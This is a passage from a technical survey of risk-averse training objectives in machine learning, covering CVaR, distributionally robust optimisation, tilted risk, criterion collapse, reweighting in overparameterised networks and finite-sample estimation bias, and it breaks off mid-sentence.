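For two groups with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and risks of 0.2 and 0.6, the average risk is 0.28 and, with κ = 1, the penalty for inequality is 0.064. The full three-step measure provably still satisfies the axioms of coherence, so training a linear classifier remains a convex problem. The groups can also be combinations of characteristics, such as sex and race together. This matters because a model can treat men and women equally, and all races equally, while treating some combinations badly.

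Group labels also reduce the influence of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels in every group are wrong, the errors raise every group's average loss by a similar amount and have little effect on which group is worst. CVaR over individual examples doesn't average within groups, so mislabelled examples alone can fill the tail.

### When the worst losses come from noise

In a simple example, every input is the same, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The model predicts a probability q for label 1, so its log loss is −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0. Because log loss is a proper loss, ERM predicts the true probability, 0.9.

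For CVaR, suppose that q is above 0.5, so the examples labelled 0 have the larger loss. If α is above 0.1, the worst fraction α contains all of these examples and a fraction α − 0.1 labelled 1:

CVaR = [(α − 0.1)(−log q) + 0.1 × (−log(1 − q))]/α

This is ordinary log loss for data in which the share of zeros is 0.1/α instead of 0.1, so it is lowest at

q = 1 − 0.1/α

The formula gives a value above 0.5 only when α is above 0.2. For α of 0.2 or less, CVaR is lowest at exactly q = 0.5. It rises as q moves above 0.5, and it rises as q moves below 0.5 because the examples labelled 1 then have the larger loss and make up more than a fraction α of the data.

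| α | Predicted probability of label 1 | Average loss | Loss when the label is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 or less | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Whether predicting 0.8 instead of 0.9 is cautious depends on which mistake is worse, but minimising CVaR can make a model underconfident in both directions regardless. Suppose label 1 means that a tumour is malignant, and that half the patients have a 90% chance of malignancy and the other half a 10% chance. Minimising CVaR at α = 0.5 gives predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, which understates the risk for the first group and overstates it for the second. A doctor who feared missing a cancer would want the true probabilities, and would order a biopsy for anyone above, say, 5%. At α = 0.2 every patient gets 0.5, so the doctor can no longer use the predictions to distinguish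 the two groups.

The bound on group losses still holds here. The examples labelled 0 are a group with a tenth of the data, and at q = 0.5 their average loss is only 0.69. But this group is defined only by its labels, and no model could identify its members from the inputs. Improving their predictions means worsening the predictions for all the other examples.

Wrong labels can also push a minority group out of the tail. Suppose 80% of examples have a loss of 0.1, a minority group with 10% has a loss of 1.0, and another 10% have wrong labels and a loss of 3.0. At α = 0.1 the CVaR is 3.0. Halving the minority's loss does not change the CVaR, so the objective gives no incentive to reduce that loss. The CVaR is still an upper bound on the minority's loss, but the wrongly labelled examples determine its value.

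Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary's corrupted examples can easily resemble a minority group, and they left open whether any algorithm could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

### Discarding the largest losses first

In 2021 Runtian Zhai and colleagues proposed distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO) as an answer to that question. They had found that distributionally robust training performed poorly and unstably on large real datasets, and traced part of the problem to outliers. DORO removes a fraction ε of the examples with the largest losses, then computes CVaR or the worst average over a χ² ball on the rest. They reported better and more stable results than the same objectives gave without the removal step.

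In the example with a minority and wrong labels, removing the worst 10% takes out exactly the wrong labels. CVaR at α = 0.1 on the remaining examples is 1.0, the minority's loss, so any improvement for the minority lowers it. If the minority had a loss of 3.0 and the wrong labels 1.0, the same step would remove the minority. DORO therefore works only if outliers have larger losses than neglected groups.

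The choice of ε matters too. In the log-loss example, removing a fraction ε below 0.1 leaves a share (0.1 − ε)/(1 − ε) of zeros, so with CVaR at α = 0.5 the prediction is

q = 1 − 2(0.1 − ε)/(1 − ε)

The prediction is 0.8 for ε = 0 and about 0.895 for ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.1, all the zeros are removed and the prediction becomes 1. The best ε depends on how much noise the data contain, which developers rarely know.

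### Favouring small losses

If large losses mostly come from wrong labels, it may be better to give them less weight than ERM does. *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* defines inverted optimised certainty equivalents for this purpose:

the maximum over η of η − E[φ(η − L)]

Here φ is the same kind of penalty as in an ordinary optimised certainty equivalent. With the CVaR penalty, this gives the average of the k smallest losses instead of the k largest. Some methods for noisy labels already work this way. In one, two networks train side by side, and each selects its lowest-loss examples for the other to train on.

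With the exponential penalty, the inverted measure is the tilted risk at negative t. If 1% of the data are replaced by examples with a loss of 1,000, the average loss rises by about 10, but the tilted risk at t = −1 rises by only about 0.01. *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* proves limits on this kind of change for the inverted versions of tilted risk, mean-variance and CVaR. These limits apply to the measured risk of a fixed model, so they only partly explain why training on small losses works despite wrong labels.

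In the log-loss example, minimising the average of the smallest 90% of losses moves the prediction from ERM's 0.9 to 1. This is correct if the true label is always 1 and the zeros are recording errors, but badly overconfident if a tenth of the cases really are zeros. The data are identical in both situations, so no method can distinguish them using the losses alone.

Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, compared positive and negative t on synthetic data that arrived one example at a time. With a single example, the logarithm in the tilted risk cancels the exponential and leaves the ordinary loss, so they dropped the logarithm and weighted each gradient by exp(tL), where L is the example's loss.

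The first task was to recover the line y = 0.52x − 2 from data in which 10% of the points came from a parallel line four units higher. The fitted line stayed close to the true one at t = −0.5, but the outliers pulled it upwards at t = 0.5. The second task was to detect a class made up of the unusual 10% of points. Training with t = 0.2 found more of them than ERM did but also raised more false alarms, while training with t = −0.2 missed about half of them.

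Yıldırım and colleagues concluded that the sign of t should depend on the role of the high-loss examples, and called for ways to choose it automatically. They could choose the correct sign because they had generated the data. Their experiments used small linear models, so they do not show how to choose the sign when a dataset contains both neglected groups and wrong labels.

### Regret instead of loss

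Another approach uses each group's regret, which is its average loss minus the lowest average loss that any model in the class could achieve on that group. Noise raises both terms, so the subtraction cancels much of its effect.

Suppose a model must predict the same number for everyone, and its loss is the squared error. A noisy group makes up 80% of the data, and its true value is 3 or −3 with equal chance. A clean group makes up the other 20%, and its true value is always 2. A prediction θ gives the noisy group an average loss of θ² + 9 and the clean group a loss of (θ − 2)².

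| Criterion | Prediction θ | Regret of the noisy group | Regret of the clean group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| Worst group's loss | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Worst group's regret | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minimising the worst group's loss puts all the weight on the noisy group, whose loss cannot fall below 9, and leaves the clean minority worse off than ERM does. Minimising the worst group's regret balances the two groups. Alekh Agarwal and Tong Zhang proposed this criterion in 2022 for a set of possible test distributions and called it minimax regret optimisation. They proved that minimising the worst-case loss does not guarantee a small regret on every distribution in the set, but that their method does under suitable conditions.

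The learner has to know which groups or distributions to consider, because each needs its own best model for comparison. If every subset of the data counts as a group, the criterion can fail again. In the log-loss example, the best prediction for the examples labelled 0 is q = 0, which has zero loss, so their regret equals their loss.

The same limitation applies to *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026), which minimises the CVaR of regret for models whose predictions feed into a planning problem. For example, a model predicts travel times, and a solver uses them to pick the fastest route. Regret in this case is how much longer that route takes than the one that turned out to be fastest. Because the fastest route is identified in hindsight, an unpredictable delay can still produce regret.

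In their example, route A always takes 30 minutes, while route B takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 5 minutes on the rest. At α = 0.1, the CVaR of travel time is 30 for A and 40 for B, which favours A. The regret of A is 25 minutes on days when B is fast, and the regret of B is 10 minutes on the other days, so the CVaR of regret is 25 for A and 10 for B, which favours B. But B is slower on nine days out of ten and takes 36.5 minutes on average. An ambulance service would presumably prefer A, so a low tail regret is not always what a risk-averse person wants.

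Because CVaR is concave in the distribution, the CVaR of all examples pooled together is never lower than the average of the CVaRs for each situation, as Mandi and colleagues also show. The worst losses in the pool include both unlucky outcomes and situations that the model handles badly. Telling them apart would require several outcomes for the same situation, and training data usually contain only one.

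The method gives each training example a weight that rises smoothly from near zero to near one as its loss passes the threshold. It was tested on standard benchmarks altered so that some options were good on average but occasionally very bad. In the worst 10% of cases, average regret fell from 11.04 with SPO+, a standard loss that bounds regret from above, to 5.07 with the weighting on a routing problem, and from 20.54 to 8.07 on a packing problem.

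Much of that gain came from SPO+ performing poorly on the altered data. A model trained on ordinary squared error scored 5.36 on routes, which is within the variation between runs, and 10.73 on the packing problem. On the unaltered benchmarks, the weighted and unweighted versions of SPO+ had almost the same tail regret, at 0.39 and 0.38 on routes and 1.62 and 1.61 on the packing problem.

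## When a new objective selects the same classifier, from 2018

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate e, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one). Under this loss, replacing the average with conditional value at risk (CVaR) or most other risk measures does not change which classifier is best. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, calls this criterion collapse, meaning that whatever minimises one criterion also minimises another.

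### Counting errors

Take a classifier with error rate e. If e is below α, the worst fraction α of examples contains every error and some correct answers, so the average loss there is e/α. If e is α or more, the worst fraction contains nothing but errors. Therefore

CVaR(L) = min(1, e/α)

At α = 0.2, classifiers with error rates of 5% and 10% have CVaRs of 0.25 and 0.5, so the more accurate one has the lower CVaR. Classifiers with error rates of 30% and 40% both have a CVaR of 1, so they tie. No classifier has a lower CVaR than the most accurate one, and a less accurate one can tie with it only if every available classifier has an error rate of at least α.

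Other measures also become functions of e alone:

| Risk measure | Value at error rate e | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | min(1, e/0.5) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Value at risk, α = 0.15 | 0 if e ≤ 0.15, otherwise 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tilted risk, t = 1 | log(1 + 1.718e) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Spectral risk, g(u) = √u | √e | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Worst average over a χ² ball, r = 0.5 | e + √(e(1 − e)) up to e = 0.5, then 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

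None of these values falls as e rises, because of monotonicity, the axiom that a loss that is never larger than another cannot be riskier. If U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 when U is below e and 0 otherwise, then lowering e never raises the loss for any U, so a monotone measure cannot rise. If the measure depends only on the loss distribution, the same ranking holds for two real classifiers that err on different examples.

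The mean-variance criterion is not monotone, so it can rank classifiers differently from their error rates. A classifier with error rate e scores e + κe(1 − e). At κ = 2, one that is always wrong scores 1.0, while one that is wrong three times in four scores 1.125. Such a reversal can happen only if at least one of the classifiers is wrong more than half the time, so it rarely matters.

### From worst cases to certainty equivalents

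Hu, Niu and colleagues proved the result for distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) over a φ-divergence ball in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016, published at a conference in 2018). If a classifier's worst-case error, meaning its highest average error over the ball, is below 1, another classifier has a higher worst-case error exactly when it has a higher ordinary error rate. If the worst-case error is 1, it is also 1 for every less accurate classifier. This also holds on a finite sample, so someone who trains several models and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case error on held-out data will keep the one with the lowest ordinary error, unless the worst-case error is 1 for all of them.

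Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, proved the counterpart for CVaR using the formula min(1, e/α). They assumed that each input has one true label and that classifiers are deterministic. If the best error rate is below α, ERM on the 0-1 loss and CVaR minimisation have the same solutions.

Holland extended collapse to value at risk and to every optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) whose penalty φ never decreases. For a fixed threshold η, the OCE's total cost on the 0-1 loss is

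η + (1 − e)φ(−η) + eφ(1 − η)

Since φ(1 − η) is at least φ(−η), for every η this total never falls as e rises, so its minimum over η never falls either. If φ is strictly increasing, as it is for the tilted risk, the OCE and the error rate have exactly the same best classifiers.

### Training on a surrogate loss

A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the error count unchanged, so the count is a poor guide for gradient steps. Classifiers therefore train on a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which takes many values. The argument from error rates no longer applies, and risk measures can rank models differently, but the trained models may still give the same answers.

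Hu and colleagues proved that, for models with a single output, including neural networks, any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. DRO weights each example by some nondecreasing function h of its loss, so its gradient is the average of h(Lᵢ)∇Lᵢ. This is also the gradient of the ordinary average of a loss whose slope is h(L) times as steep. For the usual two-class losses, and under a mild condition, the steeper loss is also a valid surrogate, meaning that minimising its average over all possible functions gives the most accurate classifier. In their view, DRO therefore makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers but still targets only accuracy on the training distribution.

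Holland's surrogate theorem for OCEs assumes two classes, labelled −1 and 1, and a loss that is a convex function of the margin, which is the label times the model's score. It also assumes that φ is differentiable and strictly increasing, and that the model class contains every measurable function. Under these assumptions, if the OCE of a sequence of models approaches its lowest possible value, their error rate approaches its lowest possible value too. The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed η, the transformed loss η + φ(L − η) is still convex in the margin and decreasing at a margin of zero, which are the standard conditions for a valid surrogate.

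Tilted risk, for example, pulls predicted probabilities towards one half but never across it, so the predicted class is the same at every t. Even at t = 10, a true probability of 0.8 becomes a prediction of 0.53.

The theorem does not apply to CVaR because its φ is flat below zero, so examples with losses below the threshold have no influence. In the earlier example with identical inputs and 90% of labels equal to 1, minimising CVaR at α of 0.2 or less gave a prediction of exactly 0.5. The classifier then has to break a tie, and if it answers 0, it is wrong 90% of the time. In this example, CVaR can therefore only match ERM's accuracy or do worse.

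### Regression, probabilities and limited models

Collapse concerns accuracy, so it does not imply that two objectives give the same surrogate loss, predicted probabilities or regression model. The theorem on surrogates also does not cover model classes that leave out some functions, as every practical class does.

In regression, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters afterwards, and changing the objective changes the prediction. Suppose a model must predict one number under squared error, and the true value is 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest. ERM predicts 1. Minimising CVaR at α = 0.5 gives 2, because the tens make up a fifth of the worst half of cases but only a tenth of all cases. More data would not remove the difference. Hu and colleagues agree that DRO can make regression robust in this sense, but warn that it can also make the model extremely sensitive to outliers.

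Predicted probabilities matter whenever the cut-off for acting is not one half. If a doctor orders a biopsy when the predicted chance of cancer is above 5%, a patient whose true chance is 3% would have a biopsy under tilted ERM at t = 1, which predicts 15%, but not under ERM. At a cut-off of one half, both models would still classify this patient as "no cancer", and their error rates would be equal.

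For limited models, Holland gives an example with three points on a plane. The points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) have labels 1 and −1. A third point, farther out at (2, −2), has label 1. There are only two classifiers to choose from. Classifier 1 scores a point by its second coordinate minus its first, which is right for the two nearer points and badly wrong for the distant one. Classifier 2 reverses every score. If the two nearer points make up 95% of the data, the logistic loss gives:

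| Criterion | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 95% |
| Mean loss | 0.32 | 2.02 |
| Tilted risk, t = 1 | 1.35 | 2.08 |
| Tilted risk, t = 2 | 2.52 | 2.10 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 4.02 | 2.13 |

The mean and the mildly tilted risk favour Classifier 1, but CVaR and the more strongly tilted risk favour a classifier that is wrong 19 times out of 20. A model from a richer class could fit all three points, and the conflict would disappear. Holland also explains why tilted training has helped on imbalanced data despite the theorem, noting that real models cannot represent every function and that training rarely finds the exact minimum.

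### Holding the loss near a target

Holland looked for criteria that can avoid collapse even when the model class contains every function, and turned to ones that penalise losses for being too small as well as too large. Flooding, which Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2020, minimises the distance between the average loss and a target θ. Training takes ordinary gradient steps while the average is above θ and reverses them when it falls below. A softer version, SoftAD, minimises the average of √((L − θ)² + 1) − 1. It gives each example a weight of

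(L − θ)/√((L − θ)² + 1)

which is negative for any example whose loss is already below the target.

Holland proves that when some function classifies every example correctly, Flooding and SoftAD each have a target at which no perfect classifier minimises the criterion. But the proofs use very high targets. Under the logistic loss, a perfect classifier has an average loss of at most log 2, or about 0.69, which is also the loss from always predicting one half. The proof for Flooding uses a target above 0.69, which only a classifier that makes mistakes can reach. The proof for SoftAD uses a target of 1.31, which a classifier reaches by getting every example wrong.

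For targets θ below 0.69, a perfect classifier can have a loss of exactly θ on every example, which is optimal under both criteria. Every SoftAD optimum is then a perfect classifier, because a loss below 0.69 means the model gave the right answer a probability above one half. So at ordinary targets, SoftAD also selects the most accurate classifier when a perfect one exists.

Holland then compared these two methods with CVaR, DRO over a χ² ball and tilted ERM on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FashionMNIST and SVHN. Holland trained the networks from scratch for 250 epochs (passes through the data), with cross-entropy as the underlying loss. For each method, Holland tried ten settings and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data, and ran the whole procedure five times.

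Every method could reach near-perfect training accuracy, and test accuracy was essentially the same for all of them. The best setting for tilted ERM was t = 0, which is plain ERM, in every trial on every dataset. DRO also reduced to ERM in every trial on CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST. CVaR did not reduce to ERM, as the chosen α averaged between 0.54 and 0.86, but it brought no clear gain in accuracy. The average targets for Flooding and SoftAD were between 0.01 and 0.19, far below those in the proof.

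The methods differed more in their average cross-entropy on test data, where Flooding and SoftAD tended to do much better than the rest. SoftAD also produced models with small parameters. These differences fit the distinction between accuracy and surrogate loss, but the experiment is a weak test of the theorem because it used more than two classes and chose settings by validation accuracy, which favours ERM. Holland did not report error on rare classes or the tail of the test loss, which people usually choose a risk-averse objective to improve.

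### Restricting the opponent to groups

Collapse of the error rate depends on the opponent's freedom to put extra weight on any wrong answer. Hu and colleagues removed that freedom by having the user sort the examples into groups, such as classes or places of collection, and requiring the opponent to multiply the weight of every example in a group by the same number. For a χ² ball of modest radius, the worst average error is then

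e + √(2r) × (standard deviation of the groups' error rates)

where larger groups count for more in the standard deviation.

Suppose a common class makes up 90% of the data and a rare class 10%. One classifier has error rates of 5% on the common class and 55% on the rare one, or 10% overall, while another has an error rate of 12% on both. With r = 0.5 and an unrestricted opponent, their worst-case average errors are 40% and 44%, so the objective selects the first classifier, as collapse implies. If the opponent can only reweight whole classes, the worst-case errors are 25% and 12%, and the objective selects the second.

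Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using 50 random splits of each and a relative-entropy ball. Three of the datasets show the range of results, with all figures in per cent:

| Dataset | Ordinary error: ERM | DRO | Grouped DRO | Worst error over reweighted classes: ERM | DRO | Grouped DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
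| Letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |

Unrestricted DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets, although sometimes by very little. Grouped DRO lowered the worst error on seven of them, but usually made more errors overall. On Satimage it had a higher ordinary error and did not lower the worst error. Grouped DRO depends on the user anticipating which groups will become more common. It also selects the same classifier as ERM if one classifier is the most accurate in every group, because that classifier is then best under any reweighting of the groups.

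### Ensembles that answer at random

Zhai and colleagues avoided collapse in *Boosted CVaR Classification* by using randomised classifiers instead of deterministic ones. Suppose five classifiers are each wrong on a different 10% of the examples. A randomised model that picks one of them with equal probability for each prediction has a 0.2 chance of error on half the examples and no chance of error on the rest. Its average error is still 10%, but if its loss on each example is defined as its chance of error, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.2, compared with 1 for each classifier alone. Zhai and colleagues prove that, with loss defined this way, a randomised model never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic one with the same average error.

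Whether anyone benefits depends on how often the model answers the same question. If it sorts the same customer's letters every day, spreading the mistakes over many customers protects the worst-off one. If it reads each patient's scan once, a tenth of patients still get a wrong answer, and the CVaR of their realised losses is still 1. In this example, a majority vote would make no mistakes, since at least four of the five classifiers are right on every example.

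To build such ensembles, Zhai and colleagues trained 50 or 100 networks in sequence, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier networks had got wrong. A linear program then chose the probability of using each network. On four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a set of criminal-justice records, the ensembles had a much lower CVaR than ERM at small α and about the same at large α. With 30 networks, training took three to six times as long as ERM. Improving the tail reduced accuracy on the majority group. Zhai and colleagues also warn that people could exploit the randomness, for example by applying for a credit card until the model approves them.

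### When the training loss reaches zero

Large neural networks often have more parameters than training examples and can fit every example. If all the training losses are zero, then their mean, their CVaR and their worst average over any ball are also zero, so every criterion is at its minimum. Many classifiers fit the data perfectly, and the path of the gradient steps determines which one training finds. The criterion affects that path only through the weights it puts on the examples, and those weights often have little effect on the final classifier.

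Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but this faded over 1,000 epochs. By the end, 17 networks with different weights agreed on the label of a test image 82% of the time on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. Strong L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

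The shape of cross-entropy explains much of this. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is about e⁻ᵐ, so weighting an example by 256 is equivalent to reducing its margin by log 256, or about 5.5. That matters when margins are around 5, but training can always lower the loss further by scaling up the parameters, and a shift of 5.5 is negligible once margins are in the thousands. When a linear classifier can separate the data, its boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained Byrd and Lipton's finding, including for methods that learn the weights during training.

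*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covered methods whose weights change at every step, as they do in DRO. In a linear model with squared error, more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs, each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, whatever the weights. Only one combination of the inputs, added to the starting parameters, fits every example exactly, so all methods that start from the same point must reach the same parameters if their training loss goes to zero. In a small test on six images of digits, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO, which trains on the group with the largest loss, all converged to the same 784 parameters.

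Zhai and colleagues extended this to very wide neural networks under squared error, assuming that each example's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR does not always meet that condition, because it can give examples zero weight. *Contextures* (2025) extends the result to momentum and the Adam optimiser, again provided that the training loss goes to zero. Unlike reweighting examples, deleting them changes which solutions the training steps can reach.

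L2 regularisation separates the methods only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data closely. In the test on six digits, the three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1 but not with a penalty of 10. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) similarly found that group DRO failed on networks that fit the training data perfectly. With an unusually strong L2 penalty or early stopping, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

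Early stopping works because weights change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under ERM, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but not the two rare ones until step 183. With reweighting, it improved on all four at a similar rate and had learned them by about step 70. In their simplified model, ERM takes roughly √10 times as long to learn to tell the rare digits apart as the common ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the times roughly equal, but the end point is the same with or without them. Zhai and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping in practice, citing comparisons on real applications where robust methods still did not significantly beat ERM.

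Another remedy is to change the loss. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) replaced the exponential tail of the logistic loss with a polynomial one, such as 1/m. A weight of 256 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 256, and scaling up the parameters does not remove this effect. For a linear model on imbalanced data, they proved that the error of the classifier trained with the new loss on balanced test data goes to zero as the sample grows, whereas the widest-margin classifier has an error rate of at least one eighth. In their experiments with neural networks, the new loss beat reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9% in test accuracy.

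Weights also keep their effect when the model cannot fit all the data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the common practice of retraining only a network's last layer on a small new dataset. The usual weight for a rare class is the ratio of the class sizes, which is 4 if the rare class makes up 20% of the data. They derived the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates for squared error and normally distributed features. It depends on δ, the number of features divided by the number of examples:

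weight = π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) × δ/(2π₊ − δ)

Here π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the rare and common classes. With π₊ = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight is 7. The weight grows without limit as δ approaches 0.4, and beyond that point no weight can make the two error rates equal.

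## Estimating a nonlinear risk from a finite sample, from 2009

A model's true loss distribution is unknown, so training or comparing models on a risk measure requires estimating that measure from a sample. The sample average is an unbiased estimate of the mean at any sample size, but sample estimates of nonlinear risk measures are not guaranteed to be unbiased. In 2009, Maurer and Pontil had to widen the margin in their bound when they replaced the unknown variance with the sample variance. Later work has mostly studied the plug-in estimator, which computes the risk measure on the sample as if the sample were the whole distribution.

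### Why a sample understates the tail

Suppose a model has a loss of 5.5 on a tenth of the population and 0.5 on everyone else. Its true conditional value at risk (CVaR) at α = 0.1 is 5.5. On a sample of ten examples, the plug-in estimate is the largest loss. In 35% of samples, no example has the large loss, so the estimate is 0.5. In the other 65% it is 5.5, so the average estimate is 3.76. Samples with several large losses don't offset the underestimates, because no estimate can exceed 5.5.

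The plug-in estimate of CVaR is too low on average because CVaR is concave in the distribution. CVaR is the minimum over η of F(η), which is the threshold η plus 1/α times the mean excess loss above it. At the threshold that minimises F for the population, the sample version of F is an ordinary average, so its expected value is the true CVaR. The plug-in estimator instead uses the threshold that minimises F on the sample, which cannot give a higher value. *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* makes the same point about every optimised certainty equivalent (OCE). Plug-in estimates of spectral risks and of the worst average over a χ² ball are also too low on average. Plug-in estimates of inverted OCEs, which favour small losses, are too high on average because inverted OCEs are a maximum over η.

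The size of the bias depends on how many losses lie near the threshold. The table compares the two-value loss with an exponential loss of mean 1, for which P(L > r) = e⁻ʳ and the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.303. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the estimates for the exponential loss.

| Sample size n | Tail examples, αn | Average estimate, two-value loss (true 5.50) | Average estimate, exponential loss (true 3.303) | Standard deviation, CVaR | Standard deviation, mean |
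|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.76 | 2.929 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.91 | 3.258 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 5.31 | 3.298 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.44 | 3.302 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

For the exponential loss, the bias shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible compared with the random error. The two-value loss takes no values between 0.5 and 5.5, so the best threshold jumps between these two values from sample to sample, and the bias shrinks only like 1/√n.

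Even a small bias matters when sample sizes differ. Splitting 100 examples with exponential losses into ten batches and averaging the CVaRs of the batches gives about 2.93, while the pooled estimate is about 3.26. A model can therefore look safer on a small test set than on a large one. The same effect occurs when training on minibatches.

### The cost of a small α

In the table, the random error of CVaR is about four times that of the mean at every sample size. Only about αn examples give information about the size of the tail losses. The others affect the estimate only by falling below the threshold.

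For one fixed model whose losses lie between 0 and 1, *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the plug-in estimate is at most of order

√(ln(n/δ)/(α²n))

Apart from the logarithm, this is 1/α times the usual error for a mean, because F multiplies each excess by 1/α. Taken literally, it means that reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a hundred times as much data for the same accuracy.

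The 1/(α√n) error bound is too pessimistic for a single model with bounded losses. At the true threshold, the excess is zero on all but a fraction α of examples, so its variance is at most α. The standard error of F there is then at most √(α/n)/α = 1/√(αn), the accuracy we would expect from averaging αn examples. With 10,000 examples and α = 0.01, this is 0.1, whereas 1/(α√n) is 1, which is uninformative for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

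### Bounds that hold for every model at once

A learner chooses the model that looks best on the sample, and a model can look best partly by luck. An estimate that is accurate for one model fixed in advance is therefore not enough. Write R for the true risk and R̂ for its plug-in estimate. Let f̂ be the model with the lowest R̂ and f\* the model with the lowest R. The excess risk splits into three parts:

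R(f̂) − R(f\*) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f\*)] + [R̂(f\*) − R(f\*)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because f̂ minimises R̂. The excess risk is therefore at most twice the largest gap between R and R̂ over all models in the class. Uniform convergence means that this largest gap goes to zero as n grows.

Khim, Leqi and colleagues (2020), in *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning*, proved such results for risks that weight losses by rank:

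R(L) = E[L w(F(L))]

Here F(L) is the fraction of losses no larger than L, and w turns that fraction into a weight. On a sample, each example's weight depends on all the other losses, so the terms of the sum are not independent and the standard theorems don't apply. Khim and colleagues replaced each example's rank in the sample with its rank in the population, which makes the terms independent, and then bounded the error this introduces.

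The error depends on the shape of w. Sample ranks are off by about 1/√n. If w is Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded, the weights are off by a similar amount and the largest gap shrinks like 1/√n. For CVaR, w jumps from 0 to 1/α at the threshold, so an error of ε in the ranks changes the weights of a fraction of about ε of the examples by the full 1/α. The root mean square of that change is √ε/α, so the proof gives a rate of only n^(−1/4), and halving the bound would take sixteen times as much data instead of four times.

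The experiments suggested that the proven bound was loose. Khim and colleagues measured the largest gap over a grid of 200 logistic regression models, with samples of 20 to 22,100 examples. The gap for CVaR at α = 0.1 shrank about as fast as the gap for the human risk, whose weights are Lipschitz.

*Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning* proved the faster rate for CVaR later in 2020 without using ranks. It treats η as one more parameter, as Rockafellar and Uryasev had done for optimisation. Every OCE is then the minimum over η of the ordinary average of η + φ(L − η), so standard tools such as the Rademacher complexity of the class apply. Each training example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, which multiplies its loss. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest average signed loss that any model in the class achieves. If it is high, the class can fit noise in the training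 data.

If losses lie between 0 and M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest gap is at most

K × [2 × (Rademacher complexity) + M(2 + √ln(2/δ))/√n]

where K is the steepest slope of φ. It is 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR. For 10,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term in the brackets is 0.039. Multiplying by K gives 0.39 for CVaR at α = 0.1 and 3.9 at α = 0.01, so at the lower level the guarantee is empty. For the tilted risk, K can be as large as exp(tM), which is 148 when t = 1 and losses reach 5. No standard OCE has K below 1, so the theorem never gives a better guarantee than for the mean.

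The same work bounds the expected loss of the model that minimises the sample OCE. If the class contains a model with almost no loss, that bound hardly depends on φ, so the full factor of K doesn't apply when a team uses a risk-averse objective only to lower the average loss.

### One sample for many risk measures

Each of these results covers one risk measure. In their 2022 paper on general risk functionals, Leqi and colleagues proved a guarantee for many measures at once by estimating the loss distribution itself. Their method has three steps.

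They begin by computing, for each model and each level r, the fraction of sample losses that are at most r. Let e be the largest error in any of these fractions, over all levels and all models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

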